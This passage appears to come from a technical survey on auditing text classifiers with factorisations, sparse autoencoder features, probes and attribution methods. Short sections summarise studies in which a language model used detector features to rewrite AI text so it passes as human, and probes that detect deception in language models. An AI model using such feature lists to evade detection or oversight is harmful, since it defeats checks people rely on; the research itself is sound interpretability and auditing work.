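In a second test, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the words "I think that" and amplified one factor while it continued the sentence. They generated 112 continuations per factor, eight at each combination of seven strengths and two signs. GPT-4o-mini gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the described concept and one for fluency. Semi-NMF scored higher than the autoencoders in every layer tested. It often did as well as or better than a supervised method that subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from those for sentences about the concept.

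Several choices affect how much this result means. The researchers gave each factor its best score over all strengths and signs, which favours factors whose effects vary widely. They used all 100 factors from semi-NMF but a random sample of 100 features from each large autoencoder, whose features may be narrower and harder to express in a short continuation. In later layers, they also derived the descriptions from the words that each factor makes more or less likely, so a match between the description and the continuation is less surprising. The automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human judgements on 50 examples.

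In an experiment on GPT-2 Large, semi-NMF found a factor for each day of the week, and these factors shared some units. Amplifying the shared units raised the scores of all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0 points. Amplifying the units unique to one day's factor raised that day's score by between 0.5 and 4.5 points and lowered the other days' scores, with two exceptions: the units unique to Thursday slightly raised "Wednesday", and those unique to Saturday slightly raised "Sunday".

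A factor's name may be too narrow for the units it contains. Weekday names were among the strongest signs of genuine news in Verma's data. If a classifier's "Monday" factor contained units that serve all seven days, an auditor who switched off every unit in it would affect the other days too. Shafran and colleagues found that factorising the factors again, with a smaller number each time, merges related ones, such as Saturday and Sunday into the weekend. An auditor could use this hierarchy to decide whether to report a single day or weekdays in general. Shafran and colleagues tested the method with fewer than 500 factors, so it is unclear how well it works with the thousands that an autoencoder provides.

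### Erasing factors from an embedding matrix

Amplifying a factor shows that it can influence the output, but the model might not depend on it in ordinary use. Removing the factor is a better test of dependence. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) removed factors to make a language model forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or the Second World War. The factors were removed from the embedding matrix, the table of vectors that represent each token before any other processing.

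Suslik and colleagues used a factorisation that allows negative numbers in both tables, so it isn't NMF. For each factor, they kept only the 1% of tokens with the largest loadings, so each factor again comes with a short list of tokens, much like a word family. They selected factors whose loadings were concentrated on tokens found in texts about the subject and not in neutral texts, and had a language model check the lists. They then subtracted these factors' contribution from the tokens' vectors.

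They compared this with two other edits to the same tokens. One replaced each vector with the vocabulary's average vector, and the other added random noise scaled to the size of the original edit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the erased subject and about similar subjects, averaged over 18 subjects. Guessing would give 25%.

| Edit | Gemma, erased subject | Gemma, similar subjects | Llama, erased subject | Llama, similar subjects |
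|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 |
| Random noise | 62.2 | 87.6 | 76.9 | 90.6 |
| Average vector | 62.8 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| Factors subtracted | 49.4 | 86.4 | 45.8 | 85.4 |

Since all three edits changed the same tokens, the choice of tokens can't explain the difference. The directions the factorisation found affect the model's answers about the erased subject much more than its answers about similar subjects.

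It is less clear that the factors contain this knowledge. Replacing a token's vector with an average one removes everything that distinguishes that token from others, yet Llama still answered 69.6% of the questions correctly, perhaps by using the other words in them. Subtracting factors removes less of each vector but lowered accuracy more. Suslik and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit and often got better results by subtracting more than the factors' full contribution. The edit may therefore have removed the tokens' original meaning and also pushed them towards a misleading one.

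Making this edit and also removing semi-NMF factors from the MLP layers lowered Llama's accuracy further, to 29.1%. The researchers then trained the model on a few paragraphs about the erased subject to see whether the knowledge would return. Accuracy rose only to 35%, compared with 70% and 76% for two existing erasure methods. Adding the embedding edit to those methods reduced the figures to 47% and 52%. This suggests that the embeddings had helped the model recover what the other edits suppressed.

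The combined edit also had side effects that one would not predict from the factors' names. After Valentine's Day was erased, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it responded to a request for a romantic film with a repetitive loop. After Harry Potter was erased, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but could no longer identify the fictional character. Suslik and colleagues found that incoherent answers were more common for tokens closely tied to the erased subject, including with methods that left the embeddings unchanged.

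An auditor can use the same type of control with a text classifier. After subtracting a suspected shortcut factor from the activations, the auditor should also make random changes of the same size to the original activations and compare how many predictions each edit alters. If the random changes alter almost as many, the first result is little evidence that the classifier relies on the factor.

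## Sparse autoencoder features as classifier inputs

Shafran and colleagues factorised activations into fewer than 500 factors, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents activations with thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An auditor can use these features instead of word families as inputs to a linear classifier. The activations may come from the classifier under audit or from a separate "reader" model, whose features describe only the texts.

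### Training the autoencoder

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. For a token with the activations *x*, it computes

*a* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc) and *x̂* = *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec.

The entries of *a* are the values of the features, and each column of *W*_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction *x̂*. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*a*‖₁,

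where the second term pushes most of the values to zero. As in semi-NMF, the values can't be negative but the directions can have negative entries. Unlike NMF, an SAE usually has many more features than the layer has units, and it calculates their values in one step instead of solving a least-squares problem for each text.

A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values. If *k* is 2 and the values after the ReLU are 2.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.1, the network sets 0.1 to zero and rebuilds the activations from the first and third features. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE of this type on a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The SAE turned each token's 768 activations into 6,144 features, with 8 active at once.

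Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the reasoning behind the design. A large collection of texts covers many concepts, but any one passage contains few of them. Single units of a language model tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, while SAE features often respond to one. The training objective does not guarantee this, since it rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction.

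### From tokens to labelled dimensions

The SAE produces a list of feature values for each token, but a classifier needs one list for the whole text. Jiang and colleagues take each feature's highest value over all the tokens. If an apology feature has the values 0, 2.1 and 0.3 on three tokens, its value for the text is 2.1. An auditor can therefore trace any value in the embedding back to a single token. A second apology changes the feature's value only if it activates the feature more strongly than the first.

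Taking the maximum also reintroduces a dependence on text length. Suppose a feature is active on a random 1% of tokens. It will be active at least once in 39% of texts with 50 tokens and in 99% of texts with 500. A classifier could estimate length from many such features, but the list of weights would show only the features' labels.

To label a feature, Jiang and colleagues show a language model 10 random phrases that activate it and 10 that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) also tests the labels. A language model writes a description from 10 documents, then uses it to guess how strongly the feature is active in 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the real values. In their main experiments, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues keep only features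 that score above 0.7.

A description can pass this test and still be too broad. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description "the name Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns. About half the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, while the rest also matched text that didn't activate their features.

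### Compared with word families

| | NMF on word counts | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| What ties a dimension to the text | Fixed strengths for words in the audited collection | A description written from sample passages |
| Context | A word counts the same everywhere | A feature's value on a token can depend on the tokens around it |
| Number of dimensions | Usually tens or hundreds | Usually thousands |
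| Main cost | Factorising one table | Running a language model on every token, and labelling the features |

The top words of an NMF factor are part of its definition, so an auditor can calculate a text's loading from the word strengths, whereas an SAE feature's label is a guess about what a large network computes. But SAE features draw on context, which lets them describe some structural cues. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts in which a language model was stuck in a repetitive loop, SAE features returned a text that repeated itself, while dense embeddings returned one about repetition.

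Jiang and colleagues' main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader and an SAE with 65,536 features. They reused existing descriptions for 61,521 of these features. The SAE's provider had removed many features related to harmful content, which may explain the gap. An auditor using the described features to examine a toxicity classifier might therefore lack some of the most relevant ones.

A person can't read 65,536 dimensions, so a classifier built on them needs an L1 penalty or some other way to select a few. In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) instead compress each document's embedding into a few bits. They train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the embedding, with penalties that control how many bits are active, how evenly the bits are used and how strongly they are correlated. On 127,600 news articles they used 16 bits, of which an average of 5.94 were active per article.

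Each bit was active in 34% to 40% of the articles, so a bit covers far more varied content than a typical SAE feature. Combinations of bits are more specific, but the 16 bits produced 12,174 combinations, of which 4,445 occurred only once. The combinations depend partly on the random start, and Iacus and Qi advise against treating them as a unique set of categories. Across several collections, the combinations matched annotations of topics, events and named entities better than annotations of emotion or evaluation. A code this short might therefore fail to capture a shortcut based on tone.

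### A detector of AI-generated text

Dugan and colleagues provide the most direct test of labelled SAE features as classifier inputs. They trained logistic regressions with an L1 penalty to distinguish human from AI-generated text, using about 610,000 documents, including output from 41 language models. They took features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B. One classifier used a public SAE unchanged, and another used the same SAE after further training on the detection texts. For a third, they fine-tuned Gemma as a detector and then adapted the SAE to the fine-tuned model's activations.

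The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The SAE classifiers use only features with label scores above 0.7. The last three columns show results on collections that differ from the training data.

| Classifier | Similar texts | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 930 stylometric features | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, without an SAE | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
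| Ordinary Gemma, public SAE | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Ordinary Gemma, further trained SAE | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, adapted SAE | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The readable version of the fine-tuned detector has nearly the same F1 as the original on the COLING tests and a higher F1 on RAID. But when the threshold is set to flag only 5% of human texts, it finds 64.5% of the generated texts in RAID, compared with 74.9% for the original. It is also a new classifier, trained on the human and AI labels rather than the original detector's outputs, so an auditor who wants to use it to explain the original would have to measure how often the two agree, as with any surrogate.

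On unfamiliar texts, SAE features from ordinary Gemma often beat the fine-tuned detector by a wide margin. The advantage may come from leaving Gemma unchanged rather than from the SAE. A logistic regression on ordinary Gemma's raw activations would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors for AI-generated peer reviews, using reviews from two machine-learning conferences. Every detector was almost perfect, including the stylometric one, which made them suspect that the detectors relied on shortcuts. The features that most affected the predictions included the following:

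| Description of the feature | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list or string | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "See" used to direct the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop or similar mark | 45,779 | 30 |

An audit based on lower-case words would find "thorough" but miss the punctuation. It is less clear whether the punctuation is a shortcut. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting pattern found in AI text across many contexts may be fair evidence. But if the pattern comes from the instructions used to generate these reviews, the detector could fail on text generated with a different prompt.

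Dugan and colleagues tested whether the features affect predictions as their weights imply by asking a language model to rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. For peer reviews, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 with the predicted ones, and 89% to 99% of features moved the score in the expected direction. For the more varied collection, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.62, and 60% to 81% of features moved the score in the expected direction. The rewrites also unintentionally changed other features, which may explain some of the difference between predicted and measured effects.

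In another test, a language model was asked to make 2,500 AI-written documents from each collection look human. With generic requests, it changed the detectors' decisions for at most 8.7% of documents. With the list of active features and three attempts, it changed 60% to 100%. The extra attempts explain part of this gap, but a single attempt with the list also did better than the generic requests. The features evidently affect the detectors' decisions, and anyone who can read them can use them to help evade detection.

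### Finding cues nobody has listed

Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly, rather than training a classifier on their features. This search is useful before any classifier exists. They measured co-occurrence by normalised PMI, which equals 1 when two features occur only together, and discarded pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet".

The test collection contained 990 ordinary texts and 10 synthetic ones with planted combinations, including Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only in some of ten attempts with the texts in different orders. This is good evidence that the method can detect rare cues, although the planted concepts all had matching features in the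 SAE.

On real texts, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to check whether the concepts in each pair occurred together. Pairs from the SAE passed this check more often than pairs from a correlated topic model, the compared method most similar to word families. In one collection, question-and-answer features occurred with software features because many of the texts came from the StackExchange websites. A classifier could use such a trace of a text's source as a shortcut, much like "(Reuters)".

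HypotheSAEs (Movva et al., 2025) is a method for finding features that predict a label. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) describe its three steps in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. An SAE converts each document's embedding into features, a regression with an L1 penalty selects the most predictive ones, and a language model describes what distinguishes the documents that activate them. Dugan and colleagues mention its findings that expressions of surprise or shock predict more engagement with news and that references to food safety predict lower restaurant ratings. These findings describe the data and don't show what any existing classifier uses.

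Features can also reflect a confounding variable. Xu and colleagues give the example of speeches about national parks, which predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed among the states. Suppose a national-parks feature averages 0.6 in western states and 0.1 elsewhere, with no difference between the parties within either region. Subtracting each region's average from the feature removes the misleading association. Xu and colleagues also subtract each group's average from the label and give rare groups more weight.

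Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of bills from the US Congress, in which they had planted known differences between two sets of texts. When the topics of interest were rare, ordinary selection recovered the planted differences with an F1 of 0.230, about the same as the random baseline's 0.228. Their correction raised the F1 to 0.534. The correction assumes that a feature's effect has the same direction in every group. When they reversed the direction between two periods, they needed a separate weight for each feature in each period.

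An auditor could apply the correction to news outlets to find what distinguishes fake from genuine articles within the same outlet. It would not help with Verma's collection, because no outlet there has both kinds of article, so subtraction leaves nothing to compare.

SAEfarer, an interactive tool by Kerrigan and colleagues for exploring a text classifier, ranks features by the classifier's mistakes. For each feature, it counts every combination of predicted and true label among the texts that activate the feature. A user can then find, for example, which features most often accompany technology articles misclassified as business. Error rates can be unreliable for rare features, since a feature active in only two texts, both misclassified, has an error rate of 100%. The tool therefore also shows how often each feature is active.

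Five PhD students who work on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier with SAEfarer. They found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles, because they sometimes couldn't tell from an excerpt whether the classifier or the human label was wrong. When they copied an excerpt into the tool, its feature values sometimes changed, because the original values also depended on the rest of the article. Some participants doubted the quality of the SAE because they couldn't interpret some of its features. The study collected opinions and did not measure whether anyone correctly diagnosed a fault.

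### Reading a dense classifier through named directions

An auditor doesn't have to train a new classifier on SAE features if the existing one is linear in its dense inputs. Let *θ* be its weight vector. Replacing the input *x* by its reconstruction *W*_dec *a* + *b*_dec gives the score

*θ*ᵀ*x* ≈ Σᵢ *αᵢaᵢ* + constant, where *α* = *W*_decᵀ*θ*.

Each *αᵢ* measures how well the weight vector aligns with one feature's direction, and is also that feature's weight in the approximate score. For example, if *θ* is (2, −1) and two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their weights are 2 and 0.4. An input with a value of 1 for both features is (1.6, 0.8), and its score is 2.4 whether it is calculated from *θ* or from the feature weights.

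Ranking features by alignment alone can be misleading. A third feature with direction (0.8, −0.6) would have a weight of 2.2, the largest of all, but it contributes nothing if it is never active in the audited texts. Standardising the weights corrects for this. The auditor also needs to check how much of the score depends on the part of *x* that the SAE does not reconstruct.

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, used alignment to examine a classifier that predicts blonde hair in photographs from CLIP embeddings, which represent images and text in the same space. They named each SAE direction after the word or phrase with the most similar embedding. With an ordinary SAE, names such as "cactus" and "polar bear" ranked highly. Many of this SAE's features respond only to images or only to text, so matching an image feature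 to a phrase can fail.

They therefore trained another SAE on pairs of images and captions. They added a penalty, Σᵢ √(*zᵢ*² + *wᵢ*²), to encourage an image with feature values *z* and its caption with feature values *w* to activate the same features. During training, they hid the same random features from both members of a pair. The leading names now included "beautiful blonde" and "blond girl", which point to the known association between blonde hair and gender in these photographs. This is a single example with images, but the calculation would work equally well for the final linear layer of a text classifier if the auditor had an SAE trained on the activations that enter that layer.

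### Whether a simpler probe does the job

The main empirical objection is that SAE features don't improve classification. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 two-class tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. As Peng and colleagues summarise the results, classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels. In a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, logistic regression on activations and prompting a language model both detected concepts better than an SAE did.

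Peng and colleagues point out that the SAE's only input is the original activations, so its features can't contain more information about a concept than the activations do. Dugan and colleagues accept that accuracy isn't the main reason to use the features and defend them as a way to make a classifier readable. That defence is fair for an audit, as long as the auditor doesn't need the features to reproduce an opaque classifier exactly. If only accuracy on a known concept matters, a probe on the raw activations is simpler.

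### Features that change, split or absorb one another

SAE training starts from random numbers and can reach different solutions, much as several NMF factorisations can fit the same data equally well. Using one public SAE makes an audit repeatable, but it doesn't show that another training run would produce the same features. An auditor who trains the SAE can check which findings recur across several seeds, as with NMF. For an auditor using a public SAE, it is more practical to compare the results with those from a different model's SAE, though differences between the models may also change the features.

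A larger SAE may also split a feature for apologies into separate features for "sorry", "unfortunately" and polite refusals. Classifier training then divides the weight among these features or drops some of them, as it does with correlated word families, and the same remedies apply. The background section of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), cites evidence that no single set of basic features holds for every SAE size. An auditor should therefore treat the features as one possible way of dividing up the activations.

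Absorption is harder to notice because a general feature stays inactive in cases that its label clearly covers. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose news-agency style and the name "Reuters" correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1, *g* and *r*, and a token has the activations *g* + *r*. With one feature for each direction, both values are 1, and the penalty applies to their sum, 2. A single feature in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the single feature. The general "news agency" feature is then inactive on that token.

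If a "Reuters" feature fires on agency articles in place of the "news agency" feature, an auditor who looked up only the "news agency" feature would wrongly conclude that those articles lack agency style. In a linear classifier, the weight of the "Reuters" feature would also include the weight for agency style, so the auditor wouldn't see it separately. Testing a feature's label on obvious examples that weren't used to write it can expose such gaps.

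### Labels that misname a feature's effect

Researchers usually check that a feature has the effect its label suggests by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to a model's activations, and then reading what the model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that the result can depend on the steering strength. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was most active in passages where the model disclaims human qualities because it is an AI. Without steering, such disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity. At a strength of 500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although fewer than half of those answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B produced coherent answers in a collective "we".

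They also found three features in Qwen that could each be suppressed without harming ordinary answers. Suppressing all three together filled recipes and repair instructions with placeholder text in 7 of 72 attempts, while random changes of comparable size did so in 6 of 2,400. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this effect, as with redundant factors.

These results concern text generation, often with changes much larger than normal activations. A linear classifier that takes SAE features as inputs uses only their values, so a label based on when a feature is active is the right kind for interpreting the classifier's weights. That label alone doesn't justify a claim about what the feature does inside the network. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no other coherent style changes among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, but the strengths that changed the style also tended to damage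 the text, so we can't tell from their search how common the problem is.

### False discoveries among thousands of features

If none of 32,768 features were related to a label, a test with the usual 5% false positive rate would still flag about 1,638 of them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each feature with a synthetic copy called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features but carries no information about the label beyond what the real features provide.

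A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then receives the real features and the copies together. The statistic for feature *j* is

*Wⱼ* = |*βⱼ*| − |*β̃ⱼ*|,

where *β̃ⱼ* is the weight of the copy. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to win, so large negative values show how many large positive ones to expect by chance. The method selects features with *Wⱼ* ≥ *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

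(1 + number of features with *Wⱼ* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *Wⱼ* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

The target *q* limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M. He took the 512 SAE features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768, and selected 129 of them at *q* = 0.1. The threshold was 0.158. At most 11 features can have scored below their copies by at least that much, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

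The guarantee requires copies that match the joint distribution of the real features, and Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian approximation. SAE features contain many exact zeros, which a Gaussian doesn't reproduce, so the 10% limit is only approximate. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active in only 5% of sentences. The initial selection by average activation would also discard many rare cues before the test began.

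The knockoff method doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. It limits false discoveries but can miss real associations, and it doesn't separate shortcuts from legitimate evidence. A feature for "(Reuters)" would easily score higher than its knockoff copy in Verma's data, because its association with the label is real. A suppressor could also be selected, since it helps to predict the label once the other features are known. Knockoffs are useful for removing chance associations from a list of features, but the auditor still has to find out what the classifier relies on.

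### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues argue that the disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept beforehand, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model more flattering. Simple methods can do these tasks using labelled examples or instructions. SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because they supply thousands of candidates without requiring labels. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that newer methods have also improved results for known concepts.

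The distinction suits audits, which often start without a suspected shortcut. However, the usefulness of SAEs for discovery still depends on how candidates are selected. In the test by Xu and colleagues, ordinary selection from SAE features did no better than the random baseline when the relevant topics were rare. Discovery is also limited to what the SAE has learned to represent.

Jiang and colleagues give an example of how discovery can lead to a simple test. They compared the features of prompts and answers in 10,000 examples used to train the language model Tulu-3. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts often accompanied a "hope" feature in the answers. When they read the examples, they found that answers to mathematical questions contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data had not found the connection.

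They then wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers. Tulu-3 had learned to produce the sentence, especially when a question had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes for programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never produced it. Once they knew the sentence, they could count it with an ordinary text search instead of the SAE.

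## Comparison with probing, attribution and counterfactual tests

An auditor who already suspects a particular cue, such as text length, can test for it without a ranked list. The auditor can probe the classifier's activations for the length of a text, or change the length and see whether the prediction changes. These two tests give different information from each other and from methods that score single words or recover the meaning of a label.

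### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal activations. To probe for length, the auditor records one layer's activations for a few thousand texts, labels each text as long or short, and trains a logistic regression to predict the label. High accuracy on held-out texts shows that the layer contains information about length. Probing requires labels for the property as well as access to the activations, so the auditor has to think of the property first.

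Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, used probes to detect deception. They had language models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a logistic regression on the activations at the end of each argument. Accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for larger ones and above 90% for larger models tuned for reasoning. Boxo and colleagues concede that asking for incorrect arguments may not produce true deception and that their explicit prompts strongly influence the results. The probes may therefore have detected the instruction to argue for a wrong answer rather than deception.

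A probe can also succeed by memorising, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe can succeed only by learning which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 points, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about the activations. A probe that scores 94% and 60% has a selectivity of 34 points, so its score is stronger evidence.

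An auditor has to adapt the control when probing for properties of whole texts. A probe cannot memorise a random label for a text outside its training data, so the auditor must assign the random labels to something that recurs across texts, such as the first word.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the classifier uses the information it detects. Suppose a refusal classifier has one unit that records text length, with an output weight of 0, and another that responds to apologies, with an output weight of 2. A probe could predict length perfectly, although length has no effect on the output. Such unused information is likely in a classifier built on a general language model, because the model's earlier training taught it to represent many properties that the new task doesn't need.

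### Removing the information

The auditor can test for use by removing the information and running the rest of the classifier. If *w* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, replacing the activations *x* by

*x* − (*w* · *x*)*w*

removes everything that this probe responds to. For *x* = (3, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the product *w* · *x* is 2.6 and the edited activations are (1.44, −1.08), whose product with *w* is zero.

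After one probe's direction is removed from the activations, a new probe may still find the property in other directions. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains another probe on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until accuracy falls to chance. Boxo and colleagues needed about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two larger ones. So an auditor who removes a single direction and sees no change in the output can't conclude that the classifier ignores the property. Boxo and colleagues only counted directions and did not run the models on the edited activations, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models use the information.

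Removing a hundred directions can erase more than the intended property. If refusals are usually both short and apologetic, the directions for length will also contain information about apologies, and the output may change because that information is gone. As when subtracting a factor, the auditor needs a control, which here means removing the same number of random directions. Training a probe for apologies before and after the removal would show how much information about them survived.

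Ravuru and Srivastava's film-review experiment shows why it is worth removing information from a model's activations as well as editing texts. Rewriting reviews without sentiment words hardly changed BERT's predictions. Erasing the directions for the eight word lists from BERT's activations with LEACE, which calculates the projection in one step, lowered its accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22%.

The two results are compatible if BERT relies on sentiment words as a group, because the erasure removes what those words have in common. Ravuru and Srivastava likewise attribute the drop to the loss of a distributed representation of sentiment. But the result comes from a single training run without a comparison to random directions, and LEACE also lowered BERT's score on natural language inference by about 15 points. Some of the drop may therefore be unrelated to the word lists.

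### Attribution within one text

Attribution methods score each word in a text by its contribution to the prediction. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, but integrated gradients and relevance propagation need access to the network.

Integrated gradients compares the input *x* with a neutral baseline *x*′, such as word vectors filled with zeros. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up how strongly the output *f* responds to each dimension on the way:

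IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* d*t*.

The scores of all dimensions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). A word's score is the sum over the dimensions of its vector.

Relevance propagation starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed, so the total is the same at every layer. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. In the word-count classifier that Arras and colleagues examined, a word's relevance is its weight times its tf-idf value, plus an equal share of the classifier's constant term.

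These methods can disagree even on a two-word text. One example is the earlier classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two cues is present, here the words "not" and "dull". Its output is *n* + *d* − 2*nd*, where *n* and *d* are 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, so the output for "not dull" is 0. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each word is 1 − 2*t*, which integrates to zero, so integrated gradients gives both words a score of 0. Deleting either word changes the output from 0 to 1, so a score based on deletion is −1 for each. LIME gives each word −1/3 if every deleted word halves the weight of a copy of the text. All three scores are correct under their own definitions of a word's contribution.

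Arras and colleagues compared relevance propagation with a simpler method based on squared gradients, using a neural network and 1,165 newsgroup posts. The two methods ranked the same word as most relevant in 81.9% of posts. Their top two words matched in 42.6% of posts, and their top four in only 4.0%.

### Adding up attributions over a corpus

To describe the classifier as a whole, the auditor has to combine scores from many texts, and the method chosen can determine the ranking. The table shows invented scores for four words.

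| Word | Scores | Total | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 0.3, 50 times | 15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "the" | 0.01, 1,000 times | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "herein" | 0.9, once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.5, 100 times, and −0.5, 100 times | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Sorry" ranks first by total and "herein" ranks first by average. "Not" ranks last by both and second by highest score. The original scores showed that "not" has opposite effects in different texts, but none of the three columns shows this.

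Arras and colleagues ranked words by their highest score in any post. In the word-count classifier, "she" came twentieth for the medicine newsgroup because it appeared 18 times in a single post. "Henry" ranked highly for the space newsgroup for a better reason, since 79.1% of its 201 occurrences in the training data were in that group. The name could well be a shortcut, and the list would have helped an auditor find it. Relevance propagation and squared gradients produced similar corpus-wide lists, but they usually ordered the words within a post differently, so similar lists are poor evidence that two methods explain individual predictions in the same way.

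Word families can reduce this loss. The auditor can add up the attributions of a family's words within each text to estimate the family's contribution to the opaque classifier's output, without a surrogate. A plot of these sums over all texts would show whether the family always shifts the prediction in the same direction.

### Concept vectors

TCAV, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, tests whether a concept chosen by the auditor raises a classifier's score for a class. To test for courtesy, the auditor collects courteous texts and random texts and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The weight vector of this linear classifier, *v*, is the concept vector. For each text of the class under study, the auditor calculates the derivative of the class score in the direction of *v*, which shows whether a small step towards courtesy would raise or lower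 the score. The TCAV score is the share of texts with a positive derivative. For example, if the class is refusals and the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 texts, the TCAV score is 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation with other random texts and with vectors that separate two random sets, to see which scores arise by chance.

The score ignores the size of the effect, so a score of 0.8 could come from tiny increases in 80 of 100 texts. If only a linear output layer follows the chosen activations, the derivative is the same for every text, and the score has to be 0 or 1. The concept vector *v* also includes any other differences between the courteous texts and the random ones. If the courteous texts are longer, *v* is partly a direction for length.

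TCAV's main disadvantage for an audit is that somebody must name the concept and supply examples before the test. It would not have found the "(Reuters)" tag unless the auditor already suspected it. A factor that a surrogate ranked highly can supply both, with its word family as the concept and the texts that load highly on it as the examples. TCAV would then test whether an opaque classifier responds to that word family.

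### Reading a detector's directions through its vocabulary

A direction in activation space has no word list, but a language model's output layer can provide one. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) uses this to interpret a detector of AI-generated text. The detector runs each text through an unmodified language model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, and averages the activations over all tokens in each layer. A logistic regression in each layer gives a direction that separates human from generated text. A second logistic regression combines the text's cosine similarities to these directions.

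They ranked the layers by multiplying the absolute weight by the standard deviation of the input, much as an auditor ranks word families. The second regression already standardises its inputs, so if they took its weights directly, this calculation counts the spread twice. They then passed each direction through the model's final layers as if it were a token's activation, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens belong to the AI end of the direction and the lowest-scoring to the human end.

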